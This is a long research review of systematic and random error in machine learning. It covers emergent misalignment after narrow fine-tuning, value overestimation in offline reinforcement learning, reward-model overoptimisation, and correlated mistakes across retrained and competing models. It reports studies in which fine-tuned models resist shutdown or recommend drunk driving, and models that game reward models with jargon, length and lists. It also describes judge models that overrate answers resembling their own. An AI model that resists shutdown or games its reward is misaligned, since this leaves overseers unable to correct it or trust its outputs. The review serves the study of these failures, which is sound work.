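The character a model takes on need not be malicious. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and other colleagues fine-tuned models on outdated bird names. The models then answered other questions as if they were living in the 19th century. Marks and colleagues mention the answer that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. The answer is wrong today but right for someone who uses those bird names. Fine-tuning on the paper's other datasets, such as lists of city names, had side effects that included a political slant.

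Only a few dozen such cases were known, and they might have been rare coincidences, so Ye and colleagues automated the search. They looked for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers that would train a very small model to show one of eight behaviours, including speaking as if in the 19th century, recommending drunk driving and resisting being shut down. A model trained on one set of everyday questions responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

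The search produced 9,119 candidate datasets, and 6,575 passed a stricter judge. The judge rescored answers that Ye and colleagues had already collected, so this step could not remove datasets that had passed because of chance in training. Some datasets lost their effect when the model was retrained. But 72% also caused their behaviour in all five other models tested, which chance cannot explain. Fine-tuning in general may account for part of this effect, since the comparison models had not been fine-tuned.

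Predicting the side effects from the data is hard. Ye and colleagues asked 21 machine-learning researchers to read datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each would cause. Most datasets caused several, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time. A version of GPT-5.6 was right 86% of the time, but it often answered that the model would resist shutdown, and always giving that answer would have been right for 67% of the datasets.

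### The same shift in only some of the answers

Emergent misalignment is therefore systematic in a limited sense. Someone who has seen a few of a model's answers can expect its answers on other subjects to deviate in the same direction, even if nobody could have predicted that direction from the training data. Fine-tuning may shift the model's activations more uniformly than its behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that fine-tuning biases the activations even on the first few words of random text.

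Whether a particular answer is misaligned is largely a matter of chance. Score each answer 1 if it is misaligned and 0 if it isn't, and take 0 as the desired value. If a fraction p of the answers to a question are misaligned, the mean squared error is p, and it splits as in the first section:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

At p = 0.2, the systematic part is 0.04 and the random part is 0.16, so 80% of the error varies from one sample to the next. At p = 0.5, the two parts are equal. Averaging the rate over several questions can understate the systematic part. If half the questions had a rate of 40% and the rest had a rate of zero, the average would be 20%, but the systematic part would be 0.08 rather than 0.04.

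Averaging reduces random errors in numerical predictions, but nine harmless answers don't cancel a tenth that recommends a crime. If each question has a 20% chance of getting a misaligned answer, a user who asks ten questions has an 89% chance of getting at least one. A tester who asks each question only once could also miss the problem on most of them.

Some of the variation in answers that looks random to a user is a systematic response to details of the wording. Li and colleagues made 200 versions of each of the eight original questions by adding random word fragments to the end. They sampled 30 answers to each version and averaged their scores for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the model, these averages had a spread of 52 to 74 points. If that is the gap between the highest and lowest average, much of it could be chance. Even if all the versions had the same one-in-five chance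 of an answer scoring 100, with all other answers scoring 0, the highest and lowest of 200 such averages would typically differ by about 40 points. But chance does not explain all the differences, because a direction that Li and colleagues had fitted to other questions partly predicted them, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

Other side effects of training are much more consistent. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) looked for behaviours that released models had picked up from their training data and used in the wrong context, such as refusing a harmless request. Rewording the prompts in 20 ways made these failures only slightly less frequent. However, the study had searched for repeatable failures, so its results don't show how consistent such side effects usually are.

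### Whether "error" and "extrapolation" are the right words

Some of the fine-tuned models' answers, such as false medical advice or the claim about 38 states, are errors in the same sense as in the earlier cases. But the question of what a language model would do as ruler of the world has no true answer. One can still measure how much more often the fine-tuned model gives a certain kind of answer than the original does. This difference has a sign and can be systematic or random, but calling it an error requires a decision about how the model should behave. For the mean squared error above, that decision was to set the desired value to 0.

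What counts as an error is clearer in an older example from the video game CoinRun. An agent learned to run through levels and collect a coin, which always lay at the far end during training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a 2022 study, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" had earned the same reward in training, just as "write insecure code" and "be malicious" both fit the code examples. The agent competently pursued one wrong goal, whereas Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and not directed at any goal.

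The term "extrapolation" only partly fits here. Questions about boredom or marriage lie outside the fine-tuning data, but the model saw plenty of similar text in its original training. In curve fitting, errors grow with distance from the data, whereas the misalignment that Li and colleagues measured was strongest close to the fine-tuning data and faded with distance. Far from those data, the model largely behaves as it did before fine-tuning. "Spillover" would be a better word, because the harm comes from a learned change that spreads too far rather than from a lack of data, which causes the errors in curve fitting.

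## Agents that choose the actions whose value they overestimate

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a program that controls a robot, to earn as much reward as possible over time. A network estimates the value of every available action, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimate. This makes the agent more likely to take an action if the network overestimates its value. Even if the network's errors average to zero over all actions, they are mostly positive for the actions the agent takes.

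The value Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ per step, often 0.99. After a step that earned reward r and led to situation s′, training moves the estimate towards

r + γ · (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

Most agents keep collecting experience while they learn, but in offline reinforcement learning the agent has only a fixed dataset of recorded steps, because trying things out would be slow, expensive or dangerous. The formula still takes the highest estimate over all actions, including actions absent from the data, for which the estimates are extrapolations.

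### How choosing makes random errors one-sided

Suppose several actions are equally good, and the network's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate is then too high on average:

| Number of actions | Average overestimate of the chosen action |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

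Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) simulated this case in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* and proved that overestimation does not require independent errors. If the estimates for m equally good actions are right on average across the actions but have a mean squared error of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), or 0.33 with 10 actions and C = 1.

The error has the opposite sign from the one in the weather comparisons because the agent selects actions by their estimated value, while the evaluators selected cases by the outcome. If the estimates were ideal averages, selecting by them would not introduce bias, as in the weather check that chose cases by the forecast. But to produce such averages, the network would have to detect that the differences between the actions are only noise.

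Overestimation does harm when the actions with uncertain values are worse than the familiar ones. Suppose the data establish that one action is worth 10, while 99 unfamiliar actions are worth 8 and have estimates that vary around 8 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 99 estimates averages about 10.5, and the agent picks an unfamiliar action about 90% of the time. Overestimating every action by the same amount does no harm, since the ranking stays the same.

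### How the overestimate reaches earlier situations

Suppose an agent makes a long series of decisions, each between 10 equally good actions whose estimated values have fresh noise of standard deviation 1. At the last decision, the agent overestimates the chosen action by 1.54. The update passes 99% of this error to the decision before, where choosing adds another 1.54, for a total of 3.06. The error is 4.57 one decision earlier and approaches 1.54/(1 − 0.99) = 154 far from the end, even though no true value can exceed 100 if the agent's reward is at most 1 per step.

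A network can do even worse, because the same weights produce the estimates for familiar and unfamiliar actions. If the estimate for the best unfamiliar action is always 5% higher than the estimate for the familiar one, each update multiplies both estimates by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04. After 100 updates, they are almost fifty times as large, and they keep growing.

An agent that can still act can correct an overestimate by trying the action, getting less reward than it predicted and lowering the estimate. This correction is not always fast enough. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that a standard agent learning Atari games from its own play consistently overestimated its future score, and in the games where it overestimated most, its actual score dropped when the overestimation began.

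The remedy was to choose the action with one network and take its value from another. If the two networks' errors are independent, the second network's error on the chosen action averages zero. In practice, the second network was an older copy of the first, so their errors were not independent, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the improvement as partial.

### The same data, but a worse agent

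Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named the problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They trained agents to make a simulated one-legged robot hop. One agent collected a million steps of experience, and a second agent with the same learning algorithm learned only from that record. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

| Recorded data | Second agent |
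| --- | --- |
| The first agent's whole training, with a lot of random variation in its actions | Worse than the first agent, with unstable value estimates |
| The first agent's training with less variation, while both agents learned from the same record | Much worse than the first agent in every trial |
| A million steps by a fully trained agent | Failed to learn, with rapidly growing value estimates |

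The second experiment is the most informative because both agents had the same data and algorithm, but only the first agent's choices produced new data, which could correct its overestimates. In the experiment with expert data, the data were good examples to imitate but contained little about what happens after a bad action. The second agent soon preferred actions the expert never took.

For comparison, Fujimoto and colleagues recorded 5,000 random steps in two much simpler tasks. The same algorithm learned both successfully, presumably because random actions covered most of what could happen. So an agent can learn from data it didn't collect if the data cover the actions it might choose.

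### Restricting the actions or lowering their estimates

Fujimoto and colleagues also proposed a remedy in which a second network, trained to imitate the data, generates several possible actions for the current situation. The agent may adjust each action slightly, then takes the one with the highest estimated value. The method amounts to imitation if the network generates only one action and no adjustment is allowed, and to ordinary reinforcement learning if the actions and adjustments are unlimited.

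The restricted agent matched or beat the agent that had collected the data in every task. When Fujimoto and colleagues trained it on data from an expert whose actions they had replaced with random ones 30% of the time, it did much better than this noisy expert. However, the agent cannot use a good action that is missing from the data. On expert data, it did worse when they allowed larger adjustments, and plain imitation outperformed it even with small ones.

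Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, left all actions available but changed the loss:

usual loss + α · (average Q of the actions the agent favours − average Q of the actions in the data)

The added term lowers the estimates of actions that the agent tends to choose but the data rarely contain. A larger α makes the estimates more pessimistic. Kumar and colleagues compared predicted with actual values for the hopping robot, using data from a mediocre agent and data from various stages of an agent's training. Positive numbers are overestimates.

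| Method | Mediocre agent's data | Data from various stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest estimate of 2 networks | 26 trillion | 15 million |
| Lowest estimate of 20 networks | 885,000 | 2,470 |
| BEAR, which keeps the agent close to the data | 4 | 1,399 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −7 | −11 |
| The same without the last term of the loss | −157 | −23 |

The 20 networks help test the noise explanation. If their errors were independent and 10 actions were equally good, the action with the highest "lowest of 20" estimate would be underestimated by about one standard deviation. A large overestimate therefore means that the errors were not independent. The networks may still have started with different errors, because such ensembles usually train towards a common target, which spreads one network's error to the rest.

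On a scale where an expert scores about 100, conservative Q-learning scored 110.5 on a mixture of random and expert data, compared with 10.1 for imitation. On expert data alone, the two scored almost the same, at 109.9 and 109.0. The weakness of conservative Q-learning is that its penalty favours common actions whether or not they are good. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that performance fell in two walking and running tasks as the share of random data increased.

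*SMAC* (2026) calls value errors the main problem that offline methods try to overcome, and says that most methods still use one of these two remedies, either keeping actions close to the data or lowering the value estimates for unfamiliar actions. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead reduces the buildup of error by choosing actions with less uncertain value estimates for the updates.

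### Language models and their reward models

The reward models that score a language model's answers during fine-tuning usually learn from people's comparisons of answers. Best-of-n, a simpler way to use a reward model, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Both fine-tuning and best-of-n tend to favor answers that the reward model overrates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* without asking people about every answer. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and treated its scores as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on the large model's comparisons and optimised language models against them. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

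They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The true quality, relative to the start, followed

best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · ln d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, or about 150 answers, with a gain of 1. With 60,000 answers, the gain is only 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true quality fell more slowly.

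The problem persists with newer kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model learned to give medical answers that met a list of criteria. On a separate test, its true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score used for training rose to 72%. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal reasoning lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 test cases. Its answers became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

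More comparisons help, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated Gao's experiment, using the scores of a 70-billion-weight model as the true quality. The highest true quality that best-of-n reached grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by only 40%. A fit with ln M was almost as good, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

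### Noise and learned preferences

In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the reward model gives the best possible estimate of quality from noisy comparisons. Optimising harder against such an estimate never lowers expected quality, so the theory explains how high quality peaks but not why it then declines.

Gao and colleagues model the score as the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Expected quality then rises by Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) for each extra point of score, or by half a point if the variances are equal. Since this kind of noise alone would not make quality fall, they attribute the decline mostly to extrapolation. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

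The argument has exceptions. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, the highest scores are mostly due to errors, and the average quality of the selected answers can fall back to where it started. If the noise is independent of quality, the average cannot fall below that level, because a better answer is still more likely to get a high score. It can fall below if the noise is larger for bad answers, as with the 99 unfamiliar actions. Independent noise alone therefore cannot explain the legal model's loss of accuracy, but the shape of such a curve does not by itself prove that the reward model had learned to prefer jargon.

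A two-state example by Fujimoto and colleagues shows an error that involves no noise. Action A gives a reward of 1 in the first state and nothing in the second. The data contain only the best behaviour, which is A in the first state and B in the second. A method that generalises by action gives A the same value in both states, about 50.3 with γ = 0.99, and B about 49.7. It therefore chooses A in the second state and gets no reward. Retraining on these data would repeat the error each time, because the error comes from how the method represents actions.

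### An experiment to separate them

To separate random from systematic error, one can train many reward models, choose an answer with one, and score it with the others and with people. If the first model scores the answer 12, the others average 10.5 and people score it 8, then 1.5 points of the error are particular to the first model and 2.5 are common to all the models. Each model needs separately collected comparisons, because models trained on the same labels also share the noise in those labels.

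Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues came close to this design in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five models and fine-tuned each with five random seeds, which produced 25 reward models. These had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when one reward model picked the best of several answers, models from other pretraining runs scored its picks significantly lower than models from the same run did. Part of the error was therefore specific to the pretraining run, and repeating only the fine-tuning would not have revealed it.

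Averaging reward models removed some of this error. The summary that a single reward model with 3 billion weights scored highest beat the original language model's summary 85.3% of the time. Averaging five such reward models raised this to 87.3% when they came from the same pretraining run and to 90% when they came from different runs. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons, so the figures may be too favourable.

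Averaging did not remove the rest of the error. After reinforcement learning against the combined score, about half of the answers in a dialogue task contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries became twice as long. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging more and more reward models removes the harm if their errors average to zero, but not if the models share a bias.

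Researchers can test a suspected preference for some feature more directly by changing only that feature. They could write the same answers as lists and as ordinary paragraphs, then compare the reward models' scores with people's ratings. If nearly all the models score the lists higher and people do not, the preference is a learned bias. If it were noise, some models would score the lists higher and others the paragraphs.

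Correcting one such preference may not be enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

New human comparisons of the optimised model's current answers can correct a bias nobody has identified, much as an agent corrects its estimates by acting. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit of splitting a fixed amount of optimisation into k rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the rounds' distances add up to d, the final quality rises by β · d · ln k. Going from one round to two then helps as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining on new feedback slows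 over-optimisation, but that each round brings a smaller gain.

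## Which errors are shared by retrained copies and by different models

Eisenstein and colleagues found that part of a reward model's error was specific to its pretraining run and the rest was common to all the models in the study. One can make the same comparison for any network by training it again, or by taking a network that somebody else trained, and checking whether the mistakes recur. The published results seem to conflict, since retrained copies of one model can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs, yet language models from competing companies often choose the same wrong answer.

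### One hundred copies of BERT

The best-known evidence for randomness comes from BERT, an early language model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned it 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies had the same pretrained weights and training examples, and differed only in the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the examples. On ordinary test questions, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

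McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentences designed to defeat the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. By this shortcut, "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". The table gives the copies' accuracy on five kinds of sentence for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50%.

| Kind of sentence | Worst copy | Average | Best copy |
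| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra phrase, as in "the judge behind the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive read as active | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The first four rows show how much can depend on the random seed, but even there the copies share most of the error. If a fraction p of the copies get a sentence wrong, the shared part is a fraction p of the total error, as with the misaligned answers of fine-tuned language models. The shared part is at least 81% of the error on swapped subjects and objects, 99% on passives, and 55% even on the sentences with "and". It equals these minimums if all sentences of a kind are equally hard.

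The copies also shared many errors on the ordinary test. All 100 got the same 526 of its 9,815 questions wrong, about a third of a typical copy's mistakes. McCoy and colleagues point out that some of these questions arguably have a wrong answer in the dataset.

The copies that handled the sentences correctly seem to have learned a different kind of solution from the ones that relied on the shortcut. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites an analysis by Juneja and colleagues, who found the two groups in separate basins of the loss landscape. Moving the weights from one basin to the other means passing through higher loss, so further training on the same examples is unlikely to stop a copy from relying on the shortcut.

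### Underspecification

A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. The term comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), which illustrates it with an epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how many days a person stays infectious. The early data determine only this difference. β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day, but at the peak, 30% of the population is infectious in the first case and less than 5% in the second.

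A mismatch between the training data and the intended use is the more familiar explanation for failures outside that data, and it should give all retrained copies the same defect. D'Amour and colleagues instead looked for differences between copies, and found some in every field they examined. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger one. The ± figures are standard deviations between copies, in percentage points.

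| Classifier | Ordinary photographs | Altered photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 ± 0.1% | 19.7 ± 2.4% (pixelated) |
| BiT | 86.2 ± 0.1% | 46.2 ± 1.9% (changed contrast) |

A copy's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on altered ones. Ordinary test scores were also a poor guide to how much language models relied on shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. They checked whether each copy rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these preferences and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across copies, although all the copies did about equally well on the ordinary test.

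D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. Performance varied more between copies on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. Two copies gave about equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed clearly on the fifth. The evidence from a skin-disease classifier is weaker. Accuracy within several skin types varied between copies, but the researchers found that small samples could explain most of this variation, except perhaps for one skin type.

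Sampling noise in a finite test set can exaggerate the differences between retrained copies. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's error rate varied between copies by 0.80 points on the test set, but would vary by an estimated 0.21 points on unlimited test data. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so sampling noise accounted for little of its variation.

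The image results also contain more shared error than the emphasis on differences between copies suggests. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points on average, over 20 times the standard deviation between copies, so choosing a different random seed could not have avoided the loss.

The copies also often give the same wrong answer to the same image. On ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the ResNet-50 copies were right 25.9% of the time and two copies agreed 49.1% of the time. Both could be right on at most 25.9% of the images, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 23.2%. That is at least 31% of the images both got wrong. Random wrong answers would coincide less than 1% of the time, because there are over a hundred classes.

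### Repeating the experiment with newer models

Researchers rarely retrain large language models just to compare the copies, because of the cost. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases, used three fine-tuning seeds. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) used five and found that the effect of the seed depends heavily on the task. The standard deviation of scores between copies was 3.6 points on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, but under 0.3 points on a test of recognizing whether two questions mean the same thing. These were ordinary benchmarks, so the results don't show how much copies differ on unfamiliar inputs.

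Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements never gave a city's coordinates, so each network had to learn its own map. They then fine-tuned the networks to calculate the angle between two lines, each connecting a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning question, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test questions mixed the two groups.

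Accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%, although the networks had almost the same loss after pretraining. Picking networks by low loss hardly helped, since only two of the 27 with the lowest loss reached 30% accuracy. As with the reward models, changing the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than changing the pretraining seed. Most networks failed here too, with 216 of the 278 scoring about 20% or less.

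Yang and Park also tested the cause by supplying each city's true coordinates inside the network, which raised accuracy on mixed questions from 17% to 90%. Supplying the wrong cities' coordinates left it at 17%. They then trained two bad networks to reproduce a good network's learned representation, which raised their accuracy to 28% and 27%. Training them to reproduce the good network's outputs left their accuracy at about 7%. The good and bad networks' outputs already agreed on most of the pretraining text, so they contained little information about why one network generalised and the others didn't.

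The transfer also worked in Pythia-160M, a small language model with several versions pretrained from different seeds. On unfamiliar questions that require combining two facts, copying a better version's representation raised accuracy from 25.6% to 40.3%. This is good evidence that the effect is not limited to maps of cities, but Pythia-160M is thousands of times smaller than the leading models. Larger models might vary less, or vary only on harder questions.

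### Correcting agreement for chance and accuracy

Comparing models from different developers takes more care, because two good models agree on most questions simply by being right. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and each question has four options:

| | Questions |
| --- | --- |
| Both right | 72 |
| Only the first right | 8 |
| Only the second right | 8 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9 |
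| Both wrong, different answers | 3 |

They agree on 81 questions. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. A third of those 4% would be the same wrong answer, which brings the expected agreement to 65.3%. The corrected similarity is the excess agreement as a share of the largest possible excess:

(0.81 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.45

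A value of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means that they always agree. Two independent models with 95% accuracy would agree on about 90% of the questions and still score 0.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a refined version of this measure that replaces each answer with the probabilities a model gives to all the options. An older measure, error consistency, is based only on whether the models are both right or both wrong, so it would count the three questions with different wrong answers as agreement and give 0.5.

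A simpler approach is to look only at questions that both models get wrong. In the example, they choose the same wrong answer on 9 of these 12 questions (75%), compared with the 33% expected if they chose wrong answers at random.

### The same wrong answers from different companies

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Helm, which had 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

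Sharing a developer increased agreement by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Sharing an architecture added another 8 on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on Helm. According to Kim and colleagues' regression, when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, this rises to about 74%. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

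Goel and colleagues also found, using their measure, that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. The trend was stronger in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of it.

Errors in the answer keys might partly explain why agreement on wrong answers rises with accuracy. Suppose 5% of a test's questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. If a model knows the right answers to all of those questions and scores 90% on the test, half of its apparent errors come from the key. For a model that scores 50%, at most a tenth do. Two strong models would then often be counted as agreeing on a wrong answer when both are right. Neither study separates this effect from shared misconceptions in its main results,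 so the rise is less certain than the high level of agreement among models in general.

Shared errors matter when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had a large Qwen model mark other models' answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% on the multiple-choice version, while the smaller Qwen model scored 41%. Across nine models used as judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's got higher marks than their accuracy could explain.

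Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms uses a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviews the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' rankings were unrelated, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would be left out. Some of this gap is desirable, because accurate rankings would also agree about unsuitable applicants. The simulation therefore gives only an upper limit on the harm from shared errors.

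### Agreement on the line

Agreement between models can also help estimate their accuracy on unfamiliar data, which is useful because measuring agreement doesn't require knowing the right answers. Across many image classifiers, accuracy outside the training distribution follows a straight line when plotted against accuracy inside it, after a standard transformation:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy outside) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy inside) + b

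where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that when this holds, the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree follows almost the same line. One can therefore find a and b from agreement alone and use them to convert a known accuracy inside the distribution into an estimate outside it.

For photographs with artificial fog, the agreement line had a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. A network with 95% accuracy on clear images has Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645, so the formula gives 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.19, which corresponds to an accuracy of 88.3%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%. A refined version of the method had an average error of 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points on seven of the eight shifts with a clear line, and 3.9 points on the eighth.

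The line is consistent with the finding that ordinary accuracy doesn't predict which copy will do best on altered photographs. Baek and colleagues compared networks whose ordinary accuracy differed widely, and over such a range, the network that is more accurate on data like its training data is usually also more accurate on other data. The copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained all had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, so their differences on altered photographs appear as scatter around the line.

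Nobody has fully explained why the two lines match. The accuracies of random forests and other older methods also fall on a line, but their agreement falls on a different one. If unfamiliar inputs led all the networks to the same wrong answers, their agreement would stay high while their accuracy fell, and the lines would separate. In the data where the method works, errors therefore don't seem to become much more alike outside the training distribution.

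Two copies of BERT agreed on 93.1% of the ordinary questions, where they were about 84% accurate. On the passive sentences, the copies averaged 1% accuracy, so any two typical copies must have shared nearly all their errors and agreed on about 98% of the answers. Someone who measured only agreement would wrongly conclude that the copies did better on the passive sentences.

Baek and colleagues found no clear line in two datasets, images of cancer tissue and photographs from wildlife cameras, and their estimates there were off by about 5 points on average. Agreement was also scattered on these datasets, so a user could tell that the estimates might be unreliable. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports a worse case, in which networks that did better inside the distribution did worse outside it, so choosing the network with the best ordinary score would mean choosing one of the worst outside.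 This happened when some training labels were wrong and the inputs had many irrelevant features. More training data then raised accuracy inside the distribution but lowered it outside. The networks probably used the irrelevant features to memorise the wrong labels, which does little harm until those features change.

### One model asked the same question many times

All the comparisons so far are between networks with different weights. Hägele and colleagues instead compared repeated answers from one language model and calculated its error-incoherence, the share of the error due to variance.

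For programming tasks, the error is calculated from which of a set of tests the model's code passes. Suppose the code always passes two of four tests, always fails the third and passes the fourth half the time. Scoring a failure as 1, the third test contributes a repeated error of 1. The fourth contributes a repeated error of 0.5² = 0.25 and a variance of 0.25. The total is 1.5, and the error-incoherence, which is the variance's share of that total, is 0.25/1.5, or 17%. The same idea applies to multiple-choice questions, using the probabilities the model gives to the options.

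Error-incoherence rises with the length of reasoning even among answers to the same question. Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median length, and the longer answers were clearly more incoherent in their errors, although about equally accurate. This difference can't be due to harder questions leading to longer reasoning. It doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, though, because a question might have one wrong answer that takes a few steps to reach and several others that take many. Telling the models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in most of them.

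The results for model size are mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers of different sizes to imitate a program that minimises a function step by step. As model size increased, the repeated error fell faster than the variance. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

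*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical blog post, argues that the experiments can't support this conclusion. It objects that error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise even when models become more consistent. For example, if a weak model has a repeated error of 0.2 and a variance of 0.2, while a stronger one has 0.001 and 0.009, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 90% although the stronger model is far more consistent in absolute terms. The post also objects that a repeated error can come from a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal, as when a small model always gets the same chemistry question wrong. Finally, it argues that consistency stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments.

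In a reply, the researchers agreed that parts of their text had overstated the implications for AI safety, and they suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they measured. The link with reasoning length still stands and was accepted in the criticism as a result the paper could have reported on its own. The claim about how future systems will fail has much less support, because nearly all the tasks had a known right answer and little in them would lead a model to pursue any other goal.

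### A shared shortcut, used to different degrees

These studies can all be right because they measure different things. A fine-tuned BERT classifier always gives the same output for the same input, so its error-incoherence is zero, but retraining it can change its accuracy on examples with swapped subjects and objects from 0% to 66%. Conversely, a model might give a harmful answer to one request in five, apparently at random, and every retrained copy might do so at the same rate.

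The measure that Kim and colleagues used has a similar limitation. The sentences on which the shortcut fails have only two possible answers, so two copies that both get a sentence wrong must give the same answer. Their agreement when wrong is therefore 100%, however much their error rates differ. The type of error is the same in every copy, and the random seed affects how often a copy makes it.

One can put rough numbers on this for the swapped subjects and objects. The copies were wrong 81% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 17 points. If all the sentences are equally hard, the total error of 0.81 divides as follows:

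| Source | Size |
| --- | --- |
| Average reliance on the shortcut, common to all copies | 0.66 |
| Differences between copies in how much they rely on it | 0.03 |
| Differences from sentence to sentence within a copy | 0.12 |

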